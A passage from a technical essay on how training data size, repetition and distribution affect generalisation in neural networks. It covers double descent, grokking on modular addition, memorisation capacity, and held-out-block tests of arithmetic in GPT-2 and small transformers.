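Accuracy among finished answers hardly changed, so on this benchmark the model seems mainly to have learned to end its answers. But the questions that the one-epoch model finished may have been the easier ones, while the 16-epoch model finished nearly all the questions. Its reasoning could therefore have improved somewhat without raising accuracy among finished answers.

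Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found the same advantage from repeating a smaller dataset in a larger model, Qwen3-14B. With 640 updates and the same batch size, eight epochs on 2,500 worked solutions gave 61.7 percent on AIME 2024, and one epoch on 20,000 gave 48.0 percent. They then trained on the 20,000 solutions for eight epochs, using batches eight times larger to keep the number of updates at 640, and accuracy rose to 66.0 percent. More data therefore helped when the numbers of epochs and updates stayed the same.

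Pretraining studies have found less benefit from repetition. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* reports that, compared with fresh text, each further epoch does more damage than the one before. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports that models trained on a small, fixed amount of text did best at about four epochs. The disagreement may come partly from how researchers measure success. Pretraining studies usually measure the loss on unseen text. In the experiment by Kopiczko and colleagues, the loss on unseen solutions also got worse with repetition, even as the models solved more problems.

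### More data with the same number of epochs

Kopiczko and colleagues' results also allow a comparison closer to the one in Manchester, with more data but the same number of epochs. They had two "teacher" models, a weak one with 0.6 billion parameters and a stronger one with 8 billion, write solutions to the same kind of mathematics problem. They then trained Olmo3-7B on these solutions for either 6,400 or 25,600 updates. When the number of epochs was the same, the longer runs used four times as many solutions.

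With the strong teacher, the larger set gave higher average accuracy at every number of epochs. At 16 epochs, for example, it was 35.5 percent, compared with 26.1 percent for the smaller set. With the weak teacher, quadrupling the data never changed accuracy by more than 1.6 points. Accuracy rose at 1, 2 and 16 epochs and fell at 4, 8 and 32.

With the weak teacher, the highest share of problems that the model solved at least once in several attempts fell from 54.0 percent with 6,400 updates to 49.5 percent with 25,600. With the strong teacher, it rose from 55.0 to 66.6 percent. Kopiczko and colleagues compare the decline to earlier experiments in which a strong model at first outperformed its weak teacher and then got worse with further training on the teacher's output. That may be the reason, but the decline is small. Each year of AIME has only 30 problems, and solving four fewer of them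 would lower the three-benchmark average by 4.4 points.

The extra updates that come with a larger training set can also lower accuracy on their own. To find when this happens, Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B for 16 epochs on 20,000 solutions. With their usual learning rate, which shrank during training, accuracy held steady or kept improving on most tests. When they doubled the rate and kept it constant, accuracy fell even in mathematics, the subject of the training data.

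Further training can also damage one skill and not another. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the loss on unseen examples was lowest at about two epochs. Scores on the trained tasks stayed high with further training, but general instruction-following got worse. For one version of Qwen3-8B, it fell from 73 percent after two epochs to 34 percent after eight. The study therefore recommends adding fresh examples and staying near two epochs, which is almost the opposite of the advice from Kopiczko and colleagues.

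### When a model can only just fit its data

More data can raise error even in linear regression, which is simple enough to work out exactly. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) analyzes a learner that predicts a number as a weighted sum of d features. The learner estimates the true weights from n examples whose answers contain random noise, using gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero and runs to convergence. As n grows, the error on new examples falls, rises to a peak near n = d, and then falls again. This is called double descent in the number of samples.

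Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give an exact formula for normally distributed, independent features. The excess error, meaning the average squared error beyond the noise that nobody could predict, is

(1 − n/d)|b|² + s²n/(d − n − 1)  for n below d − 1

s²d/(n − d − 1)  for n above d + 1

and is infinite in between. In the first line, |b|² is the squared length of the true weights. With fewer examples than features, the data reveal b in only n of d directions, and (1 − n/d)|b|² is the error from the directions still unknown. It shrinks with every example. The other term is the error from fitting the noise, and it grows as n approaches d.

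Take 100 features, |b|² = 1 and s² = 0.25:

| Examples | Error from unknown directions | Error from noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| 95 | 0.05 | 5.94 | 5.99 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Always predicting zero would give an excess error of 1, about a sixth of the learner's excess error with 95 examples. Under these assumptions, the learner needs 135 examples to do better than it does with 50.

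The noise does so much damage near the peak because each new example mostly overlaps with earlier ones. With 50 examples, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent finds the smallest. With 95, there is much less choice, and only a small part of a further example points in a direction the earlier ones don't cover. If that part has length 0.1 and the noise in the answer is 0.5, the learner has to change its weight in the new direction by 0.5/0.1 = 5 to fit the example. This error spoils predictions on new problems. With 200 examples, the learner can no longer fit them all exactly, and the noise partly averages out.

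At 95 examples the learner still reproduces every training answer exactly, including the noise. If interference between stored examples were lowering accuracy, it should get those answers wrong.

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained transformers to translate from German to English. At some model sizes, training on 18,000 samples gave worse results than training on 4,000. All the models trained for 80,000 updates, which the researchers treated as training to completion. They expect that more data can worsen results when the number of examples is close to the most that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. That limit depends on how long the model trains as well as its size.

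The effect is strongest when the training answers contain errors, although Nakkiran and colleagues also found it without added errors. When they stopped each training run at the best moment, they saw no case in which more data hurt. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that in the linear regression setting used here, more data never raises the expected error if one adds the best penalty for large weights. It also describes a different kind of data for which more data can raise the error even with the best penalty. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that studies of how language models improve with scale generally show no double descent.

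### Which effects could explain the decline in Manchester

The benefit of repetition cannot explain the decline if every model really trained for the same number of epochs, because the larger sets were then repeated just as often. It is a serious possibility if a stopping rule or the learning-rate schedule cut the larger runs short. In the runs with 51,200 updates, doubling the data and going from eight epochs to four lowered Olmo3-7B's accuracy by nine points. The task was different and the model much larger, but a drop of this size would be noticeable in a bar chart.

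Poor training answers are an unlikely cause, since SymPy computed the results. Too many updates could still be the cause. The Manchester training settings seem milder than those that damaged Qwen3-14B, but a model with half a billion parameters may be more easily damaged. Kopiczko and colleagues also found that, for the same number of updates, Olmo3-7B lost more general knowledge from one epoch on a large set than from many epochs on 200 solutions. In Manchester, the larger sets had more variety and led to more updates, so Zhang and colleagues' model could have lost some of its pretrained mathematical ability for both reasons.

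Double descent could also lower accuracy with the number of epochs fixed, but only if the model was close to the limit of what it could fit. Its storage capacity was far larger than the training set, so only the short training could have brought it near that limit. But larger sets also meant more updates, which would have raised the limit as the data grew. The lack of noise in SymPy's answers also counts against this explanation. In the formula by Belkin and colleagues, however, any feature that the learner leaves out adds to the error just as noise does, so double descent might still affect a model that had only partly learned differentiation from perfect answers.

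This last explanation would be fairly easy to test. If it is right, accuracy should recover with enough data, and the dip should shrink or disappear if each training run stops at its best point. The Manchester data ended at about 4,000 examples per operation, too few to show a recovery, but the same generator could produce 8,000 or 16,000.

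## Modular addition and the amount of data needed to learn a rule

The clearest evidence that more distinct examples can shift a model from memorising to using a rule comes from modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Addition modulo 113 uses a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 42+57 is still 99, but 60+70 is 17 because the hand passes 112 and starts again at 0. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible problems, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. Each number is a single token, so the network gets no information about its digits. It starts with 42 and 57 as unrelated symbols and has to learn from the sums how they are related.

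### A late jump in test accuracy

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer with about 400,000 parameters on tables of this kind. In their best-known run, it learned division modulo 97 from half of all possible problems. It got nearly all the training problems right within 1,000 updates. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000 updates, and its accuracy there became nearly perfect only towards a million. They called this late jump grokking.

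The length of the delay depends on how much of the table is in the training set. In another task, the transformer had to combine rearrangements of five objects. When the training set held 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing one percentage point raised the time to generalise by 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, a model trained on 25 percent of the table takes five to eight times as long to generalise as one trained on 30 percent. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) also reports that training on only a small share of the table, 20 percent of the sums modulo 97, was critical for producing the delay.

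More data was not always enough. Power and colleagues' transformer memorised its training problems for the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, but it did not generalise within the allotted number of training updates, even when trained on 95 percent of the table.

### How the network adds

High accuracy on a random split could also come from good heuristics. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, ruled this out for one network by working out how it adds. They trained a one-layer transformer on about 3,830 sums modulo 113, 30 percent of the total, and its test accuracy jumped after about 10,000 epochs.

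The network turns numbers into angles. If the 113 numbers are spaced evenly around a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and going past a full turn has the same effect as starting again at 0. The network uses several such circles. On the circle with frequency k, moving from one number to the next takes k/113 of a turn, or an angle of w = 2πk/113.

The network first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. For the number a, this list contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give its position on the circle. The attention and feed-forward layers then combine the positions of a and b, using two identities from school trigonometry:

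cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This gives the position of the sum. The output layer compares it with the position of every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The score for c is the sum of these cosines over all the circles, with some circles counting slightly more than others. For the right answer, a+b−c is either 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1, while for a wrong answer every cosine is less than 1.

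A smaller clock makes this easier to see. Modulo 7, 5+4 is 2. With two circles, of frequencies 1 and 2, the scores are:

| Candidate c | Steps from the right answer | Cosine on circle 1 | Cosine on circle 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer would score highest with circle 1 alone, but only by 0.38. With 113 numbers, a single circle would give a margin of about 0.0015, which small errors could easily exceed. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

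The formula with these five frequencies explains 95 percent of the variance in the network's output scores. When the researchers deleted everything except the five frequencies from the scores, the loss fell by 70 percent. Deleting any one of the five made the loss much worse.

This is a rule, at least for these 113 numbers, since one procedure solves all 12,769 problems. It still requires some memory, because the network has to store each number's position on each circle, but far less than a table of 12,769 answers would. The rule is also narrow, because the network has no token for 200, for example, and so no position for it.

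The rule began to form long before test accuracy rose. To track this, Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies at different points in training and measured the loss on the training problems. In the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised these problems without using the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000 epochs, it relied on them increasingly, while its loss on new problems hardly changed. Test performance improved suddenly only when the network lost its memorised answers. A model can therefore have formed much of a rule while its test score still suggests pure memorisation.

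*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of frequencies and the circuits that networks use vary with the architecture and training settings. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found the circle method in a transformer that had learned to multiply modulo 113. On a 113-hour clock, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, and multiplying powers of 3 means adding their exponents. On the 7-hour clock, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The network arranges the numbers around its circles in order of their exponents. Such a rule is easy to miss. Earlier researchers who analysed such networks with the numbers in their ordinary order saw no simple pattern.

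### Why more examples favour the rule

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer an explanation based on weight decay, a common training method that adds a penalty for large weights to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + α × ½ × (sum of squared weights)

The number α sets the strength of the penalty. Once a network gets all its training problems right, it can still lower the prediction loss by giving the right answers higher scores. That usually takes larger weights, which the penalty discourages. Training therefore favours circuits (parts of the network that together produce an answer) that give the right answers high scores with small weights. Varma and colleagues call such circuits efficient.

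A circuit that memorises has to change for nearly every new example, so its weights must grow with the training set. A circuit that follows the rule already gets new examples right, so its weights don't need to grow. Memorising therefore takes smaller weights than following the rule only when there are few examples. The critical data size is the number of examples at which both circuits need weights of the same size. Above it, grokking occurs if the network learns the memorising circuit faster and then gradually replaces it with the rule-following one.

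Varma and colleagues used one-layer transformers and addition modulo 113 to measure separately how large the weights must be for memorisation and for the trigonometric method. Networks trained on random answers can only memorise. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores. For networks that relied on the trigonometric method, the weights needed did not depend on the size of the training set.

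The theory also predicts that a network should lose the rule if it continues training on too few examples. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table and then on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from 100 percent to nearly zero, which they called ungrokking. The threshold was about the same for every strength of weight decay. Ungrokking is strong evidence that the number of examples itself matters, since the second round of training contained nothing new or contradictory.

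Close to the crossover, a network can end up with both circuits. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples each, and at least six settled at partial accuracy, including one at 83 percent.

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because the network that Power and colleagues trained on division grokked without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent is also biased towards efficient solutions. This seems plausible, but the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

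### From sums to reviews and facts

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, looked for a similar threshold in language tasks. They define the critical data size as the fewest training examples a model needs to reach a chosen level of test accuracy. For addition modulo 113, a one-layer transformer stayed below 50 percent test accuracy with 1,000 or 1,500 examples. With 2,000, it memorised its training set within 500 updates and reached full test accuracy after about 3,500. With much larger sets, it did both in about 500 updates.

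Such a threshold depends on how long the network is trained, as in Charton and Kempe's experiments. Some of the networks that Varma and colleagues trained on 1,500 to 2,050 examples stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully.

The change was much more gradual when Zhu and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to tell positive reviews from negative ones. On film reviews from IMDB, accuracy rose from about 67 percent with little data to 80 percent or more, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On reviews from Yelp, cutting the training set to a tenth lowered accuracy by only about five percentage points. A few words such as "awful" are enough to classify many reviews, so a model can do fairly well long before it learns anything like a rule.

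Zhu and colleagues produced grokking on reviews only by multiplying the starting weights by ten, which slows generalisation. In this set-up, larger models needed more data to reach the same accuracy. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that larger language models usually need less, so applying this result to models with normal starting weights would be risky.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) argue in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* that the mix of examples matters rather than their number. They trained transformers on invented facts in the same form as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". The training set also included some of the conclusions that follow from two facts together, such as the year Barack's wife was born. They then tested whether the models could draw the remaining conclusions.

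In one run, the model had fitted its training data after about 14,000 updates, but until then it had never got more than 9.2 percent of the unseen conclusions right. It got nearly all of them right after about 50 times as many updates. With more conclusions per fact, the model generalised sooner. At 18 conclusions per fact, it got 96.7 percent of the unseen conclusions right before it had finished fitting the training data. But when Wang and colleagues increased the number of facts and conclusions together, the gap between fitting and generalising stayed the same.

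The amount each circuit has to store explains why. The run with 9.2 percent had about 38,000 facts to combine and 7.2 conclusions per fact. Memorising every fact and conclusion takes about 38,000 × 8.2 = 312,000 entries. A circuit that applies the rule by looking up one fact and then another needs at most two copies of each fact, or 76,000 entries. Doubling the facts and conclusions together doubles both totals, so neither circuit gains an advantage. Doubling only the conclusions nearly doubles the entries needed for memorising and adds almost none to the rule circuit.

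This is compatible with the results on modular addition. The clock always has 113 numbers, so a larger training set also has more sums per number. With 3,830 sums, each number appears about 68 times.

The rule that the model learned for combining facts did not extend to facts that Wang and colleagues had shown it only on their own, never as part of a conclusion. The model still could not combine these facts after 2 million updates. It looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, and training leads it to store a fact in the upper layers only if some conclusion requires it there. On a different task, comparing two items by an attribute, the models did generalise to facts of this kind.

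### How much a model can memorise

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, link generalisation to a different limit, the amount of information a model can hold. To measure it, they first had to separate memorisation from generalisation. A model that gives a text the probability p can compress it to −log₂ p bits, so a text that a model predicts well takes few bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge:

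memorised bits = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with both models

If the reference model can add, it needs almost no bits to encode the correct answer to a sum, so a trained model that also gives this answer has memorised nothing by this measure. A false answer chosen at random from the 112 possible wrong ones takes log₂ 112 ≈ 6.8 bits, all of which count as memorised if the trained model reproduces that answer with certainty.

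To find the maximum a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to generalise from. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704 bits. As the dataset grew, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters could hold about 5,100 such strings. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

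Morris and colleagues then trained models on passages of web text. Performance on new text began to improve only when the training set held more information than the model could store. They suggest that a full model must save space by sharing information between examples, and that this leads to generalisation. They call this grokking too, but they compared datasets of different sizes, whereas Power and colleagues compared earlier and later points in a single run.

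A model doesn't have to be full to generalise, though. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied replaced its memorised answers with a rule even though it had plenty of room for them. It has roughly 230,000 weights, which would hold about 800,000 bits at 3.6 bits each, and its 3,830 training answers take up only about 26,000 bits, or 3 percent of that.

The theory of Varma and colleagues suggests a way to reconcile these findings. Weight decay penalises memorising even when a model has spare capacity, and in modular addition a compact rule can replace all the memorised answers. Web text, however, is full of names, dates and turns of phrase that no rule predicts, and a model can lower its training loss by memorising them for as long as it has capacity.

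Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested the role of capacity directly with division modulo various primes. They measured their transformers' capacity using random answers to such problems and found it was only about 0.785 bits per parameter. Even at that rate, the 26,000 bits would fill only about 15 percent of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. Many small models with more than enough room to memorise the data learned the rule without any delay, so having that much room is not sufficient for grokking.

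Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and generalising. In their experiments, memorising random answers took about 12 × e^(11.1f) epochs, where f is the share of the model's capacity that the answers fill, or about 37 epochs for a tenth of capacity and 3,100 for half. The same answers fill more of a small model's capacity, so it memorises them slowly and finds the rule first, while a large model memorises them quickly and finds the rule later, which looks like grokking. Grokking typically began at a model size about a third smaller than the size at which memorising and generalising took equally long. Song and Ye compared only ten primes and had to recalibrate the prediction when they changed the training settings.

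Larger models may also fail to find the rule at all. In *Too Big to Think*, only the smallest of four models, with about 1,460 parameters, solved the single-digit problems left out of training. Models with 5,260 or more got none right, and the largest still failed after 1.5 million updates. But the test had only four problems (5+7, 7+5, 5−7 and 7−5), and the training set only 196. By contrast, Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on half of all the sums modulo 113 and found that, among those large enough to fit all their training answers, the larger ones generalised at least as well. The effect of model size evidently depends on the amount of data and the training settings.

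### Mixed tasks and false answers

A language model learns many tasks at once, and some of them may share a method. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), networks learned addition faster when they started with embeddings from a network that had already grokked subtraction, and learned subtraction faster when they started with embeddings from addition. Transferring embeddings between multiplication and either of the other two gave no such benefit. This fits Nguyen's finding, because multiplication arranges the numbers around the circle in a different order.

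*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports that transformers trained on two or three modular operations together generalised on each operation at a different time. Partway through training, such a model would use a rule for one operation and memorised answers for another. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that training specialist networks on separate sub-tasks made better use of limited data.

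Unrelated training data can also interfere with learning a rule. The smallest model in *Too Big to Think* could no longer solve the problems missing from its training set when that set also contained 50 statements about capital cities. It got fewer than 40 percent of all additions and subtractions right, so it probably lacked the capacity to learn both kinds of material. The larger models also failed this mixed test, but that is little evidence of interference because they had already failed without the capitals.

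Liu and Lu trained two-layer networks, which are simpler than transformers, on sums modulo 113 and replaced up to 80 percent of the training answers with random wrong ones. With that many false answers, the networks did badly on new sums. Liu and Lu then kept only the strongest frequency in the weights of each neuron, one of the network's small computing units. The reduced networks solved nearly all the new sums, while the removed part of the weights still reproduced many of the false answers. The original networks had therefore learned the rule, but the memorised answers interfered with its use on new sums.

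Du and colleagues had also found a network that internally computed true sums despite having memorised false ones, but they could not tell whether it used a rule or heuristics. Liu and Lu's network clearly uses a rule, because the frequencies they isolated closely match a known exact solution. Finding the rule required knowing what to look for, since accuracy improved much less when Liu and Lu instead removed whole neurons using a score that assumed nothing about the task.

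### What carries over to language models

The test problems in modular addition use the same 113 numbers as the training problems and are the same length. They are also held out at random, which is a less demanding test than holding out a whole region of sums. For networks whose internals researchers have analyzed, those internals provide the evidence that the network learned a rule. The evidence is weaker for other networks, and how large pretrained models add is a separate question.

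The theory of Varma and colleagues also assumes that there is nothing between memorising answers and learning the rule, but most real tasks also allow heuristics that cover many cases. A model might memorise some answers, then learn these heuristics, and never find a rule because the heuristics already work well enough. Accuracy would then rise gradually with more data, as it did on the reviews, and there might be no critical data size.

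It is probably a coincidence that the figure of 2,000 examples appears both here, where accuracy rises, and in the Manchester experiment, where it fell. On the 113-hour clock, 2,000 sums are 16 percent of all possible sums, while in the Manchester experiment a single expression had more than 2,000 versions.

If the Manchester model was memorising, the theory of circuit efficiency predicts that more data would eventually have pushed it towards a rule, and gives no reason to expect a decline. But the switch to a rule took thousands of epochs in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, and the Manchester group trained for at most ten. Their model already had mathematical knowledge from pretraining, which may shorten the process, but ten epochs could still be far too few for a new rule to replace memorised answers.

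## Removing neighbouring sums from the training set

Experiments on modular addition usually hold out test sums at random, so nearly every test sum has close neighbours in the training set. Hu and colleagues instead removed a whole block of similar sums from the training data. Models that had answered every test sum correctly after a random split failed on sums in the middle of the block. This is the most direct evidence that language models depend on examples close to the problem, but several kinds of model would fail this test, including some that add column by column.

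### The missing square

Hu and colleagues mainly used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, and GPT-2-medium, with 355 million. They fine-tuned the models separately on five tasks. The first was ordinary addition of two numbers from 0 to 99. The others were addition modulo 113, addition in base 9 (where the digits stop at 8, so 8+1 is 10), the linear function a + 2b + 3, and an old puzzle about finding how many rabbits and chickens are on a farm from the number of heads and legs.

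After training on a random 70 percent of the problems, the models solved all the others. Hu and colleagues then started again and left out a square block of neighbouring problems, which for addition meant every sum of two numbers from 40 to 60. This removed 441 (21 × 21) of the 10,000 sums, including 42+57. Each number from 40 to 60 still appeared in training with other partners, so the models had seen every token. They had also seen the answers to the missing sums. For example, 50+50 was left out, but 39+61 also equals 100.

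Hu and colleagues sampled ten answers to each sum and plotted the share of correct ones, with one number on each axis. The models did well near the edges of the square and badly further in, which left a hole in the plot. For 50+50, at the centre, the nearest training sum differed by 11 in one of the numbers. When the square covered only the numbers from 45 to 55, that distance was 6, and GPT-2 got everything right. Larger squares gave lower accuracy. Holes also appeared in squares at random locations, and they remained when Hu and colleagues repeated some training sums to make all numbers equally frequent.

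Training on 7,000 sums spread over the whole table was enough for perfect accuracy, but training on 9,559 sums with a gap in the middle was not. This does not support the idea that more data lowers accuracy, because accuracy fell when examples close to the test problems were removed.

The result also doesn't show that the models look up answers, and Hu and colleagues don't claim that they do. A stored table of sums contains no unseen sums, yet the models solved about 3,000 of them after the random split and many near the edges of the square.

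### Did the square remove part of the rule?

Hu and colleagues also trained models to write out the addition digit by digit, from the right, in a "scratchpad" before giving the answer. This greatly raised accuracy when the removed squares were 21 × 21 or larger, and the remaining errors formed triangles. The model solved 42+43 but failed on 47+48, which needs 4+4 plus a carry in the tens column, a step that never occurred in training. Hu and colleagues concluded that the model could only recite steps it had seen.

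The conclusion seems too harsh. The removed square contains every sum of two numbers from 40 to 59, and in two-digit addition only the tens column receives a carry. The training set therefore lacks four of the 200 cases of column addition (4+4, 4+5, 5+4 and 5+5, each with an incoming carry), so even a model that adds by columns could fail on the 180 sums in the square that need one of them. The sum 42+43 needs 4+4 without a carry, which appears in the training set only in the units column. The model still used it correctly in the tens column, as one would expect if it applied the same rule to both columns.

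*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) includes a baseline program that adds by columns but uses only the column cases it has observed. The program solves every sum in a random hold-out of two-digit addition and none in a test set that requires unseen combinations of tens digits and carries. It would count as case-based by Hu and colleagues' test, even though it only adds by columns.

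A square of 21 × 21 or more, wherever it lies, removes every example of at least one pair of tens digits, while the 11 × 11 square around 50+50 does not remove any pair completely. The hole thus appeared at the same size at which column cases went missing.

Missing cases can't explain all the holes, though. The models without a scratchpad did worst in the middle of the square, even though its centre, 50+50, needs no carry into the tens column. Hu and colleagues also extended the numbers to 499 and removed a square with sides of 100. All 200 cases remained in training, because the tens column of three-digit numbers supplies the cases with a carry, but there was still a hole. That seems to rule out a single procedure that GPT-2 applied to every column, but GPT-2 could still have used a separate list of cases for each column.

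One of Hu and colleagues' own examples fits the separate-lists explanation rather well. They trained Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, from scratch on base-9 addition with a square of neighbouring sums missing from the training set. The model correctly answered 400+388 with 788, but gave 500 for 400+400 instead of 800, 501 for 400+401 and 502 for 400+402. Hu and colleagues suggest that it was relying on the closeness of 400 and 388. But sums near 400+400 have answers near 800, so a model that copied or averaged its neighbours would be unlikely to answer 500. Both 400+388 and 400+400 lie inside the missing square, but the training set contained other sums with leading digits 4 and 3, and none with 4 and 4. The model got the last two digits right and failed only in the leading column, where it had no example to draw on.

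Hu and colleagues extended the range to 499 to test whether more data helps, and concluded that it helps little. But they enlarged the square of removed sums in proportion, so the distance from its centre to the nearest training sum grew from about 11 to about 51. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether more data would help with a gap of fixed size.

### The same test on a clock

This objection doesn't apply to modular addition with one token per number, because there are no columns. Hu and colleagues repeated their test on small transformers with addition modulo 59, using training settings that had produced networks using the circle method in earlier research. They removed a square of 17 × 17 sums, about 8 percent of the table, and trained five networks for 20,000 epochs. All five had holes in the removed square. Networks of the same kind trained on a random 80 percent of the table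 reached 100 percent accuracy.

This result is harder to reconcile with a rule than the results for ordinary addition. The circle method needs only each number's position on each circle, and every number still appeared in at least 42 training sums on each side of the plus sign. A network that had learned those positions and used nothing else should have correctly answered the sums removed from the square.

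Hu and colleagues did not examine these networks internally. The networks may have learned an imprecise version of the circle method, or combined it with something that works only near the training sums. Either way, the theory of critical data size needs a qualification, because its thresholds came from randomly chosen examples. Here, 92 percent of the table was not enough when the missing 8 percent were next to each other.

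### Other ways to get a hole

A model that estimates the size of the answer, without storing individual sums, would produce much the same map, including the hole. Suppose it treats addition as a smooth function of two quantities and rounds the result to a whole number. Its estimates are accurate near the training sums, but the error grows further away, and the rounded answer is wrong once the error exceeds one half.

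Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, found some support for this kind of estimation. They trained a 701,000-parameter transformer on binary addition of numbers from 0 to 127, and held out a quarter of all sums in two different ways. Accuracy on the held-out sums was still 100 percent when they had similar digits, but fell to 93.7 percent when they formed a square of sums close in value. Removing sums close in value therefore reduced accuracy more than removing sums with similar digits, as one would expect if the network computes with quantities.

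But the network still scored 93.7 percent, even though the square was much larger than the one on which GPT-2 failed. Two features of the task probably made it easier. The network wrote the lowest digit first, so it could handle carries in order. Binary column addition also has only eight cases, all of which occur outside the square. A network that had fully learned those cases would have scored 100 percent, so the result is somewhere between estimation and following a rule.

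Range-based heuristics would also produce holes, because a model can't learn the range for the forties plus the fifties if all those sums are removed from training. Near the edges of a hole, overlapping ranges learned from sums outside it might still be enough to determine the answer. It is therefore impossible to tell from the map alone whether a model uses range-based heuristics, estimates, or relies on similar sums.

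Removing a block of neighbouring sums also changes the training distribution. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies Kripke's puzzle about rules to success on held-out problems. The puzzle limits what failure shows too, because a function that adds everywhere except in the removed block fits the training data perfectly. Testing on that block shows which of the many functions that fit the data a particular training method produced, and another method might have produced a different one.

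The starting weights can make that difference. *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (2024) compares transformers that start with small and large weights on a task that combines simple operations. With small starting weights, the models learned the separate operations and could combine them in new ways. With very large ones, they memorised the answer to each training example. Hu and colleagues found holes in both pretrained GPT-2 and GPT-2 trained from scratch, but did not vary the size of the starting weights.

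Transformers can go beyond the most similar training examples when the training data contain indirect evidence of the right answer. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small transformers to predict rows of zeros and ones. A cell's next value was 1 if an odd number of three cells (itself and its two neighbours) were 1. Gray hid the outcome of one of the eight possible three-cell patterns. Changing any single cell reverses the outcome, so copying the most similar patterns gives the wrong answer. Only 8 of 80 short runs recovered the hidden outcome, but 47 of 60 longer runs on patterns that had failed at first did.

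In Gray's experiment, a wrong value for the hidden outcome spoiled later predictions that the model had to get right, so training still gave it information about that outcome. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, no training answer depended on 50+50. Gray's result therefore refutes the claim that transformers can only interpolate, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 should have solved the sums in the removed square.

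In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022), Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues also used a leave-out test, and reported rule-like generalisation from weights. Each item had two features, only one of which determined the label, and they left out a combination that was equally similar to training items with different labels. The transformers always labelled it by the relevant feature. The design comes from *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021), which reports that people typically do the same. The transformer result makes it unwise to conclude from tests on sums that transformers reason from cases in general.

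When the items were in the prompt, the small transformers relied on similarity. A pretrained model with 70 billion parameters relied partly on the rule, and one with a billion hardly did. Hu and colleagues also found that similar examples in a prompt had more influence. They gave GPT-3.5, a larger OpenAI model, ten worked examples of base-9 addition and removed them in different combinations. In all 14 cases, examples that differed from the test sum in only one digit contributed more than random ones. The researchers had chosen these cases because the examples helped a great deal in them, which may exaggerate the effect.

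### Models with more pretraining

In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned old models on about 10,000 sums for 100 epochs. They acknowledge that they mostly studied fine-tuning for specific tasks rather than how pretrained models reason. Pretraining on web text is different because numbers appear in prices, dates, tables and exercises, and no one removes a square block of neighbouring sums from the data.

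The paper's appendices suggest that pretraining matters a lot. Llama-2-7B, trained from scratch on base-9 sums of numbers up to 99, got 30.2 percent right in the missing square, compared with 92 percent after a random split. When the pretrained version was fine-tuned on base-9 addition, its accuracy showed no obvious drop inside the square. Its errors lay along diagonals, both inside and outside the square.

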